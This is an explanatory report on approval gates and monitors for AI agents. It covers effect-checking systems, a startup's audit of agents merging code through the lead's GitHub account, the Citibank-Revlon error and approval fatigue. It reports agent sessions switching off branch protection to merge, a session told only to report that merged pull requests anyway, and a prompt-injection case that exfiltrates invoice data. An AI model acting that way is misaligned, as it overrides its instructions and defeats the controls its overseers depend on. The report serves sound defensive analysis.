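Most outside services act on a request immediately, so EffectMatch can't inspect the result before it becomes permanent. Zhang and colleagues divide systems into three classes by how much control they allow:

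- **Promotable:** The system can hold a change for inspection. Examples are a database transaction, a file that a program prepares separately before replacing the original, and a website with drafts. EffectMatch can reject a mismatch before it takes effect.
- **Mediated:** The service acts at once, but only EffectMatch has the credential. It builds the request from the approved list, so the agent can't add anything, and it relies on the service to recognise repeated requests. It checks the result afterwards.
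- **Opaque:** The service doesn't meet those conditions. EffectMatch can restrict the requests that pass through it and examine whatever evidence is available afterwards, but another program may have its own way in.

If paying invoice 4711 means sending money through a bank's API, the payment is mediated at best. EffectMatch can ensure that the request contains the approved amount and account. If the bank also charges an unexpected fee, EffectMatch can record the mismatch and stop later tasks, but it can't get the fee back. If the bank's reply is lost, the verdict is "indeterminate", and EffectMatch won't resend the payment automatically.

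In a test on GitHub, the experimenters changed issues, then read back the title, text, status, labels and assignees. In 40 runs someone else had changed the title, and EffectMatch blocked the next step every time. It also blocked all 40 runs in which it couldn't read the issue back. But the wrong titles stayed on GitHub, and reading a title back doesn't show who changed it.

A company can also hold the request on its own side. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this by keeping outgoing messages and API calls in an outbox until the agent has finished its task. In one example, an agent investigates a fault, reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Each step is acceptable on its own, but the message might reveal the key. By checking the whole sequence before releasing anything, Cordon stopped the forbidden effects in all 45 risky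 test tasks. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped them in 14. An outbox would also give Dana time to read an email before it goes out, but it can't show what the recipient's system will do with the email.

### Tests with planted faults

For the database tests, Zhang and colleagues chose three tasks from a public collection: importing customers, reorganising employee records and compiling music sales charts. They worked out each task's correct result from the instructions and the starting data, without running the agent's SQL. Then they added triggers that made an extra change, left out a row or altered a value.

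EffectMatch was compared with a rule that inspects the agent's SQL, using the rule system from *AgentSpec* (2025). When the SQL contained an unapproved write, the rule caught it in all nine runs. When a trigger made the extra write, the SQL contained only approved writes, so the rule allowed it.

The business tasks came from a collection that Microsoft (2026) released for testing agents on shopping, customer support and travel. For twelve of them, the experimenters again wrote the approved results independently. They compared EffectMatch with a workflow that discards a task's changes if any tool reports an error. A larger test covered 206 tasks but took the approved result from an earlier correct run. The table counts wrong results, with each task and fault repeated three times:

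| Tasks and faults | Wrong results | Saved by the simpler check | Saved by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks, hidden changes | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks, four kinds of fault | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks, one call left out | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks, one call repeated | 138 | 138 | 0 |

EffectMatch also saved every correct result. In the larger test, the simpler workflow lost 21 of 618 correct results because a tool had reported an error from which the run later recovered. Checking the result is also more reliable than checking the calls when a run repeats a call. In the twelve-task test, 27 of the 36 runs with a repeated call still ended correctly, for example because setting a status to "cancelled" a second time changes nothing. EffectMatch accepted those 27 runs and rejected the other nine.

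The zeros in the last column aren't very surprising, because comparing a correct list with a complete record is easy. The more useful finding is that the experimenters could write the lists independently for 15 tasks and capture all the relevant changes. Because they planted the faults themselves, the tests don't measure how often real triggers cause unapproved changes.

They also switched off parts of EffectMatch one at a time. Without the comparison, it saved all 144 wrong results from the database tasks and the twelve business tasks. Without the single-use rule, replaying an approval produced a duplicate effect in all 20 runs. Without the check on who gave the approval, it accepted one from the wrong source in all 20 runs. Each fault was designed to exploit the missing part, so these results show that the other parts don't catch it, but not how much each part would matter in practice.

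#### Live agents and running time

The live tests used six business tasks and three agent setups, two with DeepSeek models and one with OpenAI's Codex. The agent reached the correct result in all 108 runs, half of them with EffectMatch, so there were no real mistakes for EffectMatch to catch.

In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the agent did the work correctly but never called the tool that ends the task, so EffectMatch never checked or saved the result. The experimenters changed the software to run the check automatically when the agent stops normally, and three new runs succeeded. A company adopting this design should expect some finished work to go unsaved in a similar way.

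The checks add little time compared with an AI model's response. On 18 simulated business tasks, the median increase was about 1 millisecond. The tasks took more than four times as long with the checks, but only because each had taken less than a millisecond without them. In PostgreSQL, checking the possible routes to a lasting effect raised the median time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

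### Who writes the list

The hardest part to automate is the approved list. The experimenters chose twelve business tasks whose requests left no choices open. Of 21 database tasks in the public collection, they supported three. Others, such as tasks that ask the agent to create a trigger, needed a different kind of check. One of the three was still ambiguous. Its detailed instructions led to nine employees, but its last sentence said ten, and the experimenters had to choose between the two numbers.

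A developer can write one rule that produces the list for any invoice from its current data, just as the cancellation rule works for different orders. The effort therefore grows with the number of kinds of action. This approach suits a company with a few important operations better than one whose agents constantly write new SQL.

The rule's author also has to know about the triggers. If the company wants a notification for every paid invoice, the list must include that notification, or EffectMatch will reject every payment. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, describes each trigger's effects in the instructions for the tool that sets it off, because the agent can't otherwise see them. The same descriptions would help people write approval rules. They would have to be kept up to date, but an outdated description would at least lead EffectMatch to reject a payment rather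 than let a change go unnoticed.

#### Running the command first

An alternative is to run the command provisionally and then ask for approval of what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a system that does this for files. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files, and the user reviews them at the end of the session before they take effect.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and reports the effects to an AI model. The model decides whether to keep them or return to a snapshot. In one example, an agent runs `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files but in this project deletes the source code. On tasks with a harmful effect hidden in a tool, Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless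 versions of these tasks. Caper isn't a human approval gate, but a person could read the same report.

This is harder with a live database. Dana can't inspect the result while the transaction is open, because the tables would stay locked until Dana answered. For this reason, PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* advises against keeping transactions open while waiting for a user. The system could instead run the command twice. On the first run, it would record the changes, roll them back and show Dana the record. If Dana approved it, the record would become the approved list for the real run, and EffectMatch would reject the result if anything had changed in between. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and details such as automatically assigned numbers would differ between the two runs.

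#### Locks and restricted databases

Even without a person waiting, the locks limit how much work the database can do. If each operation held the tables for 20 milliseconds, at most 50 could go through each second, and ordinary programs that change those tables would have to wait. For the database tasks, EffectMatch also read all 11 to 13 covered tables before and after the command, which would probably be too slow for a table with a hundred million rows. A version that relied only on the old and new values in the change log would avoid these reads.

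The administrator must also restrict how the database is set up. EffectMatch rejects unregistered functions and unsupported extensions, and nobody may change certain permissions or functions while a command is running. An old company database with hundreds of triggers could take months to prepare, though learning what those triggers do might be worthwhile anyway.

A company that mainly worries about extra notifications could start with an ordinary check inside the transaction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a check can also reject the extra write if it has the approved result and a complete record of the changes. For marking invoices as paid, one function could make the change, read the log and raise an error if it finds any other change. The rest of EffectMatch becomes more useful when approvals can go out of date, several programs handle the same task, or the next step depends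 on a service that can't roll back.

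## A merge gate at a company whose agents used people's accounts

Bashi AI, a financial technology startup, has a team of three that merged 786 pull requests in the twelve weeks to mid-October 2026. Agents had a part in most or all of them. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor tests a company's security controls. One of its controls required a second person to approve each code change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) checked every merge against this control. Manji is the company's technical lead, so the study covers Manji's own team and agents.

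Many of those agents ran on the lead's computer and used the lead's GitHub account. A session is one run of an agent on a task, and some sessions started and directed others. Any of these sessions could open, approve or merge a pull request under the lead's name.

### Branch protection as a gate

A repository can hold several branches, which are parallel versions of the code. Bashi AI's developers and agents worked on their own branches and merged finished work into the main one. GitHub's branch protection let the company set conditions for that merge:

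- An account other than the author's had approved the change.
- The required check, an automatic run of the company's tests, had passed.

Both had to apply to the exact revision about to be merged. This is a data-layer gate, because GitHub stores the code and performs the merge. The same rule applies to a click on the website, a typed command and an agent's API call.

GitHub can dismiss an approval when someone adds code after it. At Bashi AI, it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests between 28 September, when the team started working under the rule, and the end of the study. In 51 cases, someone had rewritten the branch's history, so it no longer contained the approved revision. In 29, the new commit only brought in other work from the main branch. In the other 26, someone had added to the change itself. All but one of the 84 pull requests got a new approval before merging,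 so binding approvals to revisions worked, though reviewers sometimes had to approve a pull request again when nothing important had changed.

### Recomputing the gate from stored records

GitHub doesn't produce a list of merges that should have met the rule and didn't. Manji therefore wrote a script that reads GitHub's stored records and works out the answer for each merge:

1. It finds who opened the pull request, which branch it went into, when it merged and which revision was the latest at that moment.
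2. It looks for an approval from a different account. GitHub stores a submission time and a revision identifier with each review, so the script can reject an approval that came after the merge or was for an earlier revision.
3. It looks up the required check on the same revision and tests whether it had passed before the merge.
4. It counts the merge as sound only if it finds both the approval and the check.

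Branch protection evaluates a merge only if the rule covers that branch and is switched on at that moment. If the rule is off, the merge goes through without warning. The settings page shows only the current rules, so on Friday it doesn't show that somebody suspended a rule for ten seconds on Tuesday. The script applies the same test to every merge, whatever the settings were at the time. The payment gate's invariant query works for the same reason.

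The script can make mistakes in the other direction. GitHub's history of checks may be incomplete, so a merge with no recorded check may have had one. A dismissed approval may also have been valid earlier.

How far the check can be trusted depends on who can set its result. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs*, only registered apps can create a check run, so an agent using a person's account can't create one directly. But GitHub also accepts an older kind of result, the commit status, which anyone with write access can set to "passed" unless the team specifies which app it has to come from. GitHub's records also don't show which tests the check contained when it ran. Bashi AI changed the check's contents during the study, and a check with half its tests removed would look the same.

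### Results by period

The table leaves out 63 merges of automatic updates to software libraries.

| Period and destination | Merges | Approval on the merged revision | Check passed on the merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, before 28 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
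| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the setup period the tests nearly always passed, but 264 merges had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. These merges broke no rule, because the company hadn't yet adopted the control.

The figure rose to 263 out of 263 after the company applied the rule to administrators and left it on. GitHub exempts administrators by default, so every session using the lead's administrator account had been exempt.

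The team merged more pull requests afterwards, 128.8 a week instead of 45.4, but the median time between opening and merging one rose from 1 hour to almost 22. The gate may have caused some of that wait. The team also changed its tests and worked through a backlog in the same weeks, so Manji doesn't attribute the higher merge rate or the longer wait to the gate.

### Merges outside the gate

Seventeen merges violated the control during the transition period, all while somebody had suspended part of it. On 29 September a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency procedure, scripts exempted administrators before each merge and removed the exemption immediately afterwards. Thirteen of the 17 changes were approved later, and four never were.

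Those exceptions were deliberate, and companies need a way to make them. An earlier case is harder to explain. On 25 September, an agent session applied the rule to administrators for the first time. About an hour later, another session removed it, and that session and its workers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule more than two hours later.

Manji found changes to the protection settings in the transcripts, all made by agent sessions, but the transcripts wouldn't include changes made on GitHub's website. The login that let a session approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring approval. By Anderson's standard, every session with that login was therefore part of the gate.

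#### Branches without protection

The rule covered only the main branch and the production branch. By 14 October, agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below. One engineer approved all eight. An agent session then merged the top seven, each into the one below it, in 58 seconds.

Each merge added code to the pull request below it. As a result, the session merged six of the seven pull requests with approvals for earlier revisions and before the tests had run on the latest ones. Those tests started between 8 and 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

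The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then had to enter the main branch through the bottom pull request. There GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the new revision, and the check ran before the merge. Manji considers this a reasonable design, and it seems right to let a team rearrange unfinished work without an approval for each step. But a count of approvals across the whole repository will include six that were for different code. A company should report its results separately for each branch, and extend the rule to working branches if it needs evidence for those merges too. A GitHub rule can cover all branches or only those whose names match a pattern.

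#### Failed tests recorded as passed

On 1 October, while the rule was suspended, only the team's merge script was checking whether the tests had passed. After someone reran a failed test, the script read a summary status for the pull request instead of the required check on its latest revision. It merged four changes, and the team's log recorded all four as passing, but the tests had failed on three of them and hadn't started on the fourth.

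Recomputing from the team's log would have repeated this error, but GitHub's own record of the check was correct. The script now reads the required check by name and requires that it succeeded. The company has also switched protection back on, so GitHub would block such a merge into the main branch too.

### Seventy-one approvals from the lead's account

All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October had an approval from a second account. For 192 of them, that account belonged to an engineer. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that agent sessions submitted all 71 of those approvals.

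For 57 of the 71 changes, the change itself also carried marks of an agent working for one of the engineers. One agent had written the code and another submitted the approval, but GitHub's history shows a change by one person and an approval by another. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

The lead may still have decided to accept many of the 71 changes. Some sessions relayed the lead's decision, while others had instructions to review the change critically and decide for themselves. The lead kept no record of which sessions did which, so nobody can now tell whether a person looked at all, some or none of the changes.

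Like the payment gate's `approved_by` column, GitHub's records identify only the account that approved, not who was using it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to check statements such as "a person approves every external email". Before looking at evidence, the company must specify the exact policy, the actions it covers, the records that would show whether the statement is true, and who writes each record. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It must be "undecidable" if the same records could exist whether the statement was true or false.

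Under this method, the statement "A second account approved every merge into Bashi AI's main branch" is supported. The statement "A second person decided to accept every merge" is undecidable, because GitHub's records would be the same whether the lead had carefully read all 71 changes or had never seen them. Zhao proves several results about what such records can support, but the proofs assume that an approval from a signed-in account is its holder's own, and that assumption does not hold for Bashi AI's shared account.

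The 192 approvals from engineers are also uncertain, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported using agents to draft reviews, then checking their findings before posting. Separately, any approver may not read a change closely before approving it.

#### What public records can miss

Research on public repositories faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) examined 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents and found that automated accounts performed only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. But they identified agents by account type and name, so they would have counted an agent session using the lead's account as a person. Their method would have classified all 71 approvals at Bashi AI as human.

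A merge can also look fully automated when a person was involved. In 33 of the 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change before the automated account merged it. Chung and Hassan conclude that the logs record who carried out a merge but not who decided on it. Agents in public repositories often have their own visible accounts, so the true share of agent merges there may still be small. However, Chung and Hassan's data comes mostly from mid-2025, and agents have taken on much more work since then.

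#### Approvals with conditions

Even when an engineer made the decision personally, GitHub's approval status could omit a condition the engineer had set. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. The gate allowed this because it checks only whether a review is an approval and ignores the review's text.

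Manji recommends requesting changes instead, which blocks the merge. But by default, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss a blocking review when the reviewer isn't available, and a coding agent usually has write access. To make the block reliable, the team also needs to restrict dismissals to particular people.

### A study by the person whose account it was

The lead directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe, and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. Claude, one of the tools in use, helped analyse the data and draft the paper. The potential for bias is less of a concern because the results are unflattering. The main finding is that the author's own approvals can't be relied on as evidence of a person's decision, and an audit will soon examine those approvals.

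The counts of merges with an approval and a passing check are more reliable than the finding about the 71 approvals. The counts come from GitHub's records, and one of the engineers could rerun the script to confirm them, but outsiders can't because the company won't publish the underlying data. The finding depends on matching the 71 approvals to transcripts on the lead's computer. Any missing transcripts would hide an agent's involvement, so they are unlikely to have inflated that number.

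The explanations of why each gap occurred rest on weaker evidence. GitHub's audit log wasn't available, so the history of the settings comes from the transcripts and a change log that agents helped write. The change log also contained the four false passes.

Enforcement lasted only two weeks. That showed the gate worked in ordinary use, but not that the team would leave it on during the next emergency.

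The 27% figure depends on how three people divided their work, so it is weak evidence about other companies. But the cause could easily be present elsewhere, since Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials.

### Corrections written as instructions

On 19 August the lead's agents started a research session and explicitly told it to report and take no action. But it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query, not from the session's report.

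The usual response to such mistakes was to write a rule in a file that later sessions would read. Manji counted 45 of these corrections between 21 September and 8 October:

| How the company enforced the correction | Number |
|---|---|
| A mechanism | 3 |
| A mechanism for part of it | 7 |
| The written instruction only | 35 |

An AI model helped sort the corrections and nobody repeated the classification, so a few may be misclassified. But most of them depended on a later session receiving the file and following it. The research session had received its instruction directly and still merged two changes.

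Some of the 35 may have needed only an instruction. A rule about a report's wording is hard to enforce in software, and breaking it does little harm. But GitHub can enforce a rule about merging by refusing the merge, regardless of what the session has read.

Branch protection would now stop the research session from merging unapproved code into the main branch. But if an engineer had already approved the change, the session could still merge it against its instructions, because the gate doesn't check what task the session was given. To prevent that, the session would need an account with read-only access to the repository.

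### Remedies, tried and untried

Bashi AI had tried only some of the remedies by the end of the study:

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule to administrators and leave it on | Unapproved merges through the lead's account | Yes, from 3 October |
| Make the merge script read the required check itself | Recording failed tests as passed | Yes |
| Recompute the gate on a schedule | Bypassed rules going unnoticed | Once, for the study |
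| Give agents their own identities | Agents' actions appearing under people's names | No |
| Count approvals only from listed people | Agents' approvals satisfying the gate | No |
| Let only people change the gate's settings | Agents suspending the rule | No |
| Require approval of the latest push by someone other than the person who pushed it | An account approving code it has just added | No |

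The last remedy might have blocked some of the 71 approvals, because the lead's account had also made the most recent push, which was a branch update. Manji hadn't tested whether GitHub counts a branch update as a push that needs review.

#### Separate identities and listed approvers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation, and that agents have credentials they can't transfer. If Bashi AI's agents had their own accounts, its history would at least show which approvals the agents had submitted.

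Separate accounts wouldn't stop those approvals from counting. On GitHub, the permission to open a pull request also allows an account to review one. The gate therefore has to specify whose approvals it accepts. A team can do this by listing who is responsible for which files in a code-owners file and requiring an owner's approval for every change. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

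The list has to cover every file, because the requirement applies only to files that have an owner. A new folder with no owner would be exempt. The code-owners file is also in the repository, so it needs a person as its owner too. Otherwise an agent could propose adding itself to the list and another agent could approve the change. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an alternative rule that requires a certain number of approvals from a named team.

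None of this helps if an agent can still log in as one of the listed people. An agent on the lead's computer might find a saved GitHub login and approve changes with it, as before. The logins people use to approve changes therefore need to be kept where agents can't reach them, just like a merge key. A note in the review saying "the lead decided this" doesn't prove that the lead did, because the agent can write the note.

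#### Access to the settings

Agents can do their work without the right to change the gate. On GitHub, editing the rules requires administrator access or a particular permission, and writing code requires neither. The rules can also include a list of users, teams and apps that may bypass them, so the company should check that no agent is on it. Anyone who can read the repository can view its rulesets, so a monitoring job could compare them with a saved copy, as for the payment gate, without permission to change them. To catch a ten-second suspension, the company would also need the recomputation and a log of every change.

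#### A new way to approve one's own work

Separate identities would also remove a protection that Bashi AI had by accident. While agents worked through the lead's account, GitHub treated the lead as the author of their changes and required somebody else's approval, so engineers approved 185 merges of changes that the lead's sessions had opened. If an agent opened the same pull requests under its own account, the lead could ask an agent for a change and then approve it alone, because the author and approver would be different accounts.

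GitHub's own coding agent doesn't have this gap, because GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval, according to its *Review output from Copilot*. A company using other agents would have to record who gave each agent its task. A small program could then compare that person with the approver and report the result to GitHub as a required check. The agent must not be able to write the record, or it could name somebody else as the requester.

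Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account. The company planned to give them their own identities, restrict approvals and settings to people, and decide which branches the gate should cover before the auditor tested its controls. Manji expects an auditor to attribute the existing approvals to the lead, and intends to disclose in the company's description of its system that agents submitted them.

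## When the approval is given and is wrong

A data-layer gate can guarantee that the required approvals exist, but not that the approvers understood what they were approving. At Bashi AI, nobody could tell afterwards whether a person had considered the changes approved through the lead's account. At Citibank in August 2020, three people considered and approved a payment, and the bank then sent out $894 million by mistake.

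### Three approvals for one payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the mistake in detail in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). On 11 August, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It still owed them $894 million in principal, which wasn't due for another three years.

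The easiest way to enter this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to record it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which triggered the interest payments. Flexcube wired payments out by default, so the staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that would keep the money in the bank.

Citibank required three people to handle a transaction like this:

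1. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, entered the payment. The screen offered boxes called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The bank's manual told staff to set all three to the wash account, but Ravi set only PRINCIPAL.
2. The checker, Arokia Raj, reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account.
3. The approver, a senior manager named Vincent Fratta, replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

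All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL box was enough.

As Raj completed the transfer, Flexcube displayed a warning: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" The warning didn't include the amount or whether the funds were the interest, the principal or both. Raj expected the interest to leave the bank, so "yes" was the obvious answer. The same warning would presumably have appeared if Ravi had filled in the boxes correctly.

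All three required approvals were present. Fratta gave the last one by email, but if it had been stored in a database table, a gate that checked for three authorised approvals would still have allowed the payment. A fourth approver who shared the belief about the PRINCIPAL box would have approved it too. Each person also told the next that the principal was going to the wash account, which made an independent check less likely.

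Raj found the error the next morning while comparing the previous day's debits and credits. The team first blamed a fault in Flexcube. Citibank asked for the money back. Lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million.

In February 2021 the trial judge ruled that the lenders could keep the money, because Revlon owed it to them and they'd had no notice of the mistake. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022, holding that the lenders weren't yet entitled to repayment and did have notice of the mistake. The loan had been trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, and many people thought Revlon was deeply insolvent, so an early repayment in full should have looked odd. Bloomberg's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* reports that all ten managers then agreed to return the remaining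 $504 million, and the judge dismissed the case that December. Citibank's staff had approved the transfer in about an hour, and reversing it took more than two years and an appeal.

### What the screen could have shown

The approvers checked the settings and worked out the result for themselves, wrongly. Flexcube could have calculated the result for them:

| Money | What the team intended | What the entry would do |
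|---|---|---|
| Interest wired to the lenders | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Principal wired to the lenders | Nothing | $894 million |
| Principal moved to the wash account | $894 million | Nothing |

Anyone who saw the last column would probably have stopped the payment, even without knowing what the FRONT and FUND boxes did.

The payment gate in PostgreSQL ties each approval to an exact amount, but that would have helped Citibank only if the amount had come from the approver. If the software had copied about $902 million from the pending transaction into the approval record, the two figures would have matched and the payment would have gone out. If Fratta had had to type in the amount that should leave the bank, the entry would have been $7.8 million and the database would have rejected the payment. The bank could also have compared the outgoing total with the money Revlon had sent that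 afternoon to cover the interest. That check examines the outcome, as EffectMatch does, and doesn't depend on an approver noticing the error.

People can also miss an amount that is plainly wrong. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) describes an error at Citibank's parent company in April 2024. An employee entering a payment on a rarely used backup screen failed to delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field. A second official checked the transaction and missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted. An automatic limit on the amount would have been a better safeguard than another approver.

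### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Citibank's staff misunderstood the transaction they approved, but someone supervising an agent may fully understand a request and still approve something harmful, because the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorization failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

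In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Injected instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. If the user approves, the auditor receives the data the user wanted to withhold. Checking the file's hash wouldn't help, because the agent would be sending the same file the user approved.

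A prompt that describes only the email leaves out the step that matters. A complete log of the agent's actions includes it, but the user has to find it among the other steps and connect it to the attachment. Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for the user. The screen contains:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the history of the file, next to the exact tool, file and recipient of the pending action
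- a statement, just above the decision buttons, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
- a way to open the two log entries that support the statement

The statement doesn't label the action as a violation. The user compares it with the restriction and decides.

#### The monitor behind the statement

A separate program, the monitor, supplies the facts. It records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and never relies on the agent's own account of them. For each file it also keeps the ancestry, meaning all the data the file may have come from. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it:

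`ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …`

If the agent reads a confidential table and uses only one harmless column, the new file still inherits the whole table's history. This deliberately includes too much, because the alternative is to guess which inputs mattered, and a wrong guess could omit the raw invoices from that history.

A correct file of totals also comes from the raw invoice rows, so the monitor can't distinguish it from the forbidden file by ancestry alone. It has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. The statement on the screen should probably make the same distinction, since "built from raw invoice rows" could describe either file.

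Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of safety.

### Eighty reviewers and four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the interface on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restrictions.

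| Interface | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and complete log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

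Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The complete log and the ledger contain the same facts, so the difference between the last two rows measures the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After statistical adjustment, people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than people using the log. But the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference to how many forbidden requests people approved.

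The evidence that the ledger saved time is a little stronger. It saved about five seconds per decision, though the interval only just excludes zero. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger, with a Brier score of 0.143 compared with 0.164 for the log. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes and is zero for a perfect judge. Participants found both the ledger and the log much more demanding than the short description.

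The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain that a file came from a second file, which came from a third. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for these cases.

#### When the summary is wrong

An approver who reads a confident but incorrect summary may believe it and skip the evidence, which is the automation bias the interface is supposed to reduce. This is why Hossain and colleagues link every statement in the summary to the log and show where the record has gaps. All the summaries in their user study were correct, so they don't yet know whether people would catch a wrong one.

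In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. In the seven missed cases, a user would have seen a summary that omitted the problem. When some tool records were missing, the monitor's detection rate for cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%.

Legitimate approvals also dropped, which is a concern because an interface could reduce bad approvals simply by making people refuse everything. The ledger didn't do that, but the study is too small to show that it left legitimate work unaffected.

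### Approval fatigue

Half the requests in that experiment were forbidden, which gave the volunteers good reason to read carefully. At work, nearly all requests may be harmless, and reviewers may develop approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they stop to read.

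Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automatic classifier. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

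Developers describe the same habit. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that an agent's requests get less careful review from developers who watch its output and interrupt when necessary. Reviewing less carefully may be sensible if watching catches the mistakes, but watching doesn't help with an action that takes effect before anyone can interrupt it.

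People also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A data-layer gate removes that option, but the developer can still approve everything without reading it.

### More routes, more requests

A gate that covers every route also produces more requests. Suppose a company's staff delete 10 customers a day on the admin screen, and another 190 are deleted through other routes. Once the company moves the gate into the database, the manager who approves deletions gets 200 requests a day instead of 10. At 33 seconds each, the median time with the ledger, reviewing them would take 1 hour and 50 minutes a day.

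When the data model requires approval for every deletion, a busy manager is more likely to give each request only a few seconds. If one request in a thousand is wrong, approving everything is correct 99.9% of the time, so the manager gets almost no feedback that would encourage more care.

The company can reduce the load without giving up that coverage by asking about fewer actions, making mistakes easier to undo, or making each request easier to judge.

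#### Asking about fewer actions

A company can reserve human approval for the few actions that are serious and irreversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends forbidding some actions completely. The fall in refusals after 50 prompts supports asking less often. The high rejection rate for plans is weaker evidence for this, because users may reject a plan over taste.

Software can make many of the remaining decisions. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The tired testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

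However, a classifier isn't a good replacement for human approval of the most serious actions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which are the changes that most need a data-layer gate. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the software blocks clear violations and a person decides the cases it can't resolve.

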